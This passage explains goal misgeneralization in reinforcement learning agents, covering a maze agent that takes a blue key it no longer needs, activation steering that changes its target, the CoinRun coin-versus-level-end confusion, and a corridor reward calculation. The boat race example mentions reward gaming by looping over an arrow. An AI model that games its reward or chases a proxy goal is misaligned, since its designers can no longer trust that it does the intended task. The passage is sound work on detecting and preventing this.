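Other networks may not have a separate channel for each goal. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines an agent that had to collect blue, green and red keys in that order to reach a gem. When all the locks were removed, the agent could go straight to the gem, but it still took the blue key first about 93 percent of the time. During training, it had always needed the blue key first to open the way, so it had never been trained on a case where the key was unnecessary.

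In this network, the same channels responded to every object at different strengths. Adding 4.8 to every number in one layer made the agent take the green key first 94 percent of the time. Most of the results come from one saved copy of one agent, and it was hard to predict how large a shift would work. A behavioural test like removing the locks is much easier to run, and it had already revealed the preference.

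### Whether a richer reward would have helped

A more detailed reward would have taught the CoinRun agent to pursue the coin if the intended and unintended behaviours had already differed during training but earned the same reward. The boat race gridworld meets this condition. Stepping back and forth over an arrow looks different from circling the track, so a reward for clockwise progress separates them immediately.

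Adding terms to the reward can't separate behaviours that don't differ in training. A bonus for getting closer to the coin would also be a bonus for getting closer to the end of the level. A penalty for running past the coin would never apply, because the coin was always next to the end wall. In the keys and chests maze, a penalty for surplus keys would never apply either, because there were never any surplus keys. Extra terms might still affect which of the equally rewarded goals an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are simpler or that provide more frequent feedback, so more frequent reward for approaching the coin could conceivably help, but the designer couldn't tell from training whether it had.

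The corridor shows how the reward and the training situations combine. Suppose the goal is on the left in a share $q$ of training episodes. Walking to the goal then earns, on average,

$$q \times \big(7.21 - (-2.00)\big) = 9.21\,q$$

more than always walking right. At $q = 0.02$ the advantage is 0.18. Raising the goal's reward from 10 to 100 would increase it to about 1.6, so a stronger reward does help once there are episodes in which the two goals differ. If $q$ is zero, the advantage is zero whatever the reward.

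The 2 percent that greatly helped in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and made the region larger for successive agents. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. This is probably because an agent can head for the corner and then take any cheese it finds nearby, which loses little reward when the region is small. Training situations help most when following the wrong goal in them loses a lot of reward.

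Rewarding the agent in every new situation may be impractical. Armstrong and colleagues tried a method that uses unrewarded episodes instead. Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by looking at an example of each, and the agent then trained on the chosen reward. It got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. With no one choosing, an agent trained on the average of the two rewards got the coin in 65.42 percent.

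The company that owns the method ran this test itself, on one game. The agent still needed levels where the coin was not at the end, and it got its best result only when a person said whether the coin or the end of the level mattered.

An experimenter with a small agent can look for such coincidences before training by checking the logs of a few hundred episodes for facts that are true every time the agent earns the main reward. In the original checkpoint maze, the goal is always on the far side of the tile and always 6 steps from it. The experimenter can then vary each fact separately, first in tests and, if the agent fails them, in training. This covers more possibilities than guessing which wrong goal the agent has learned.
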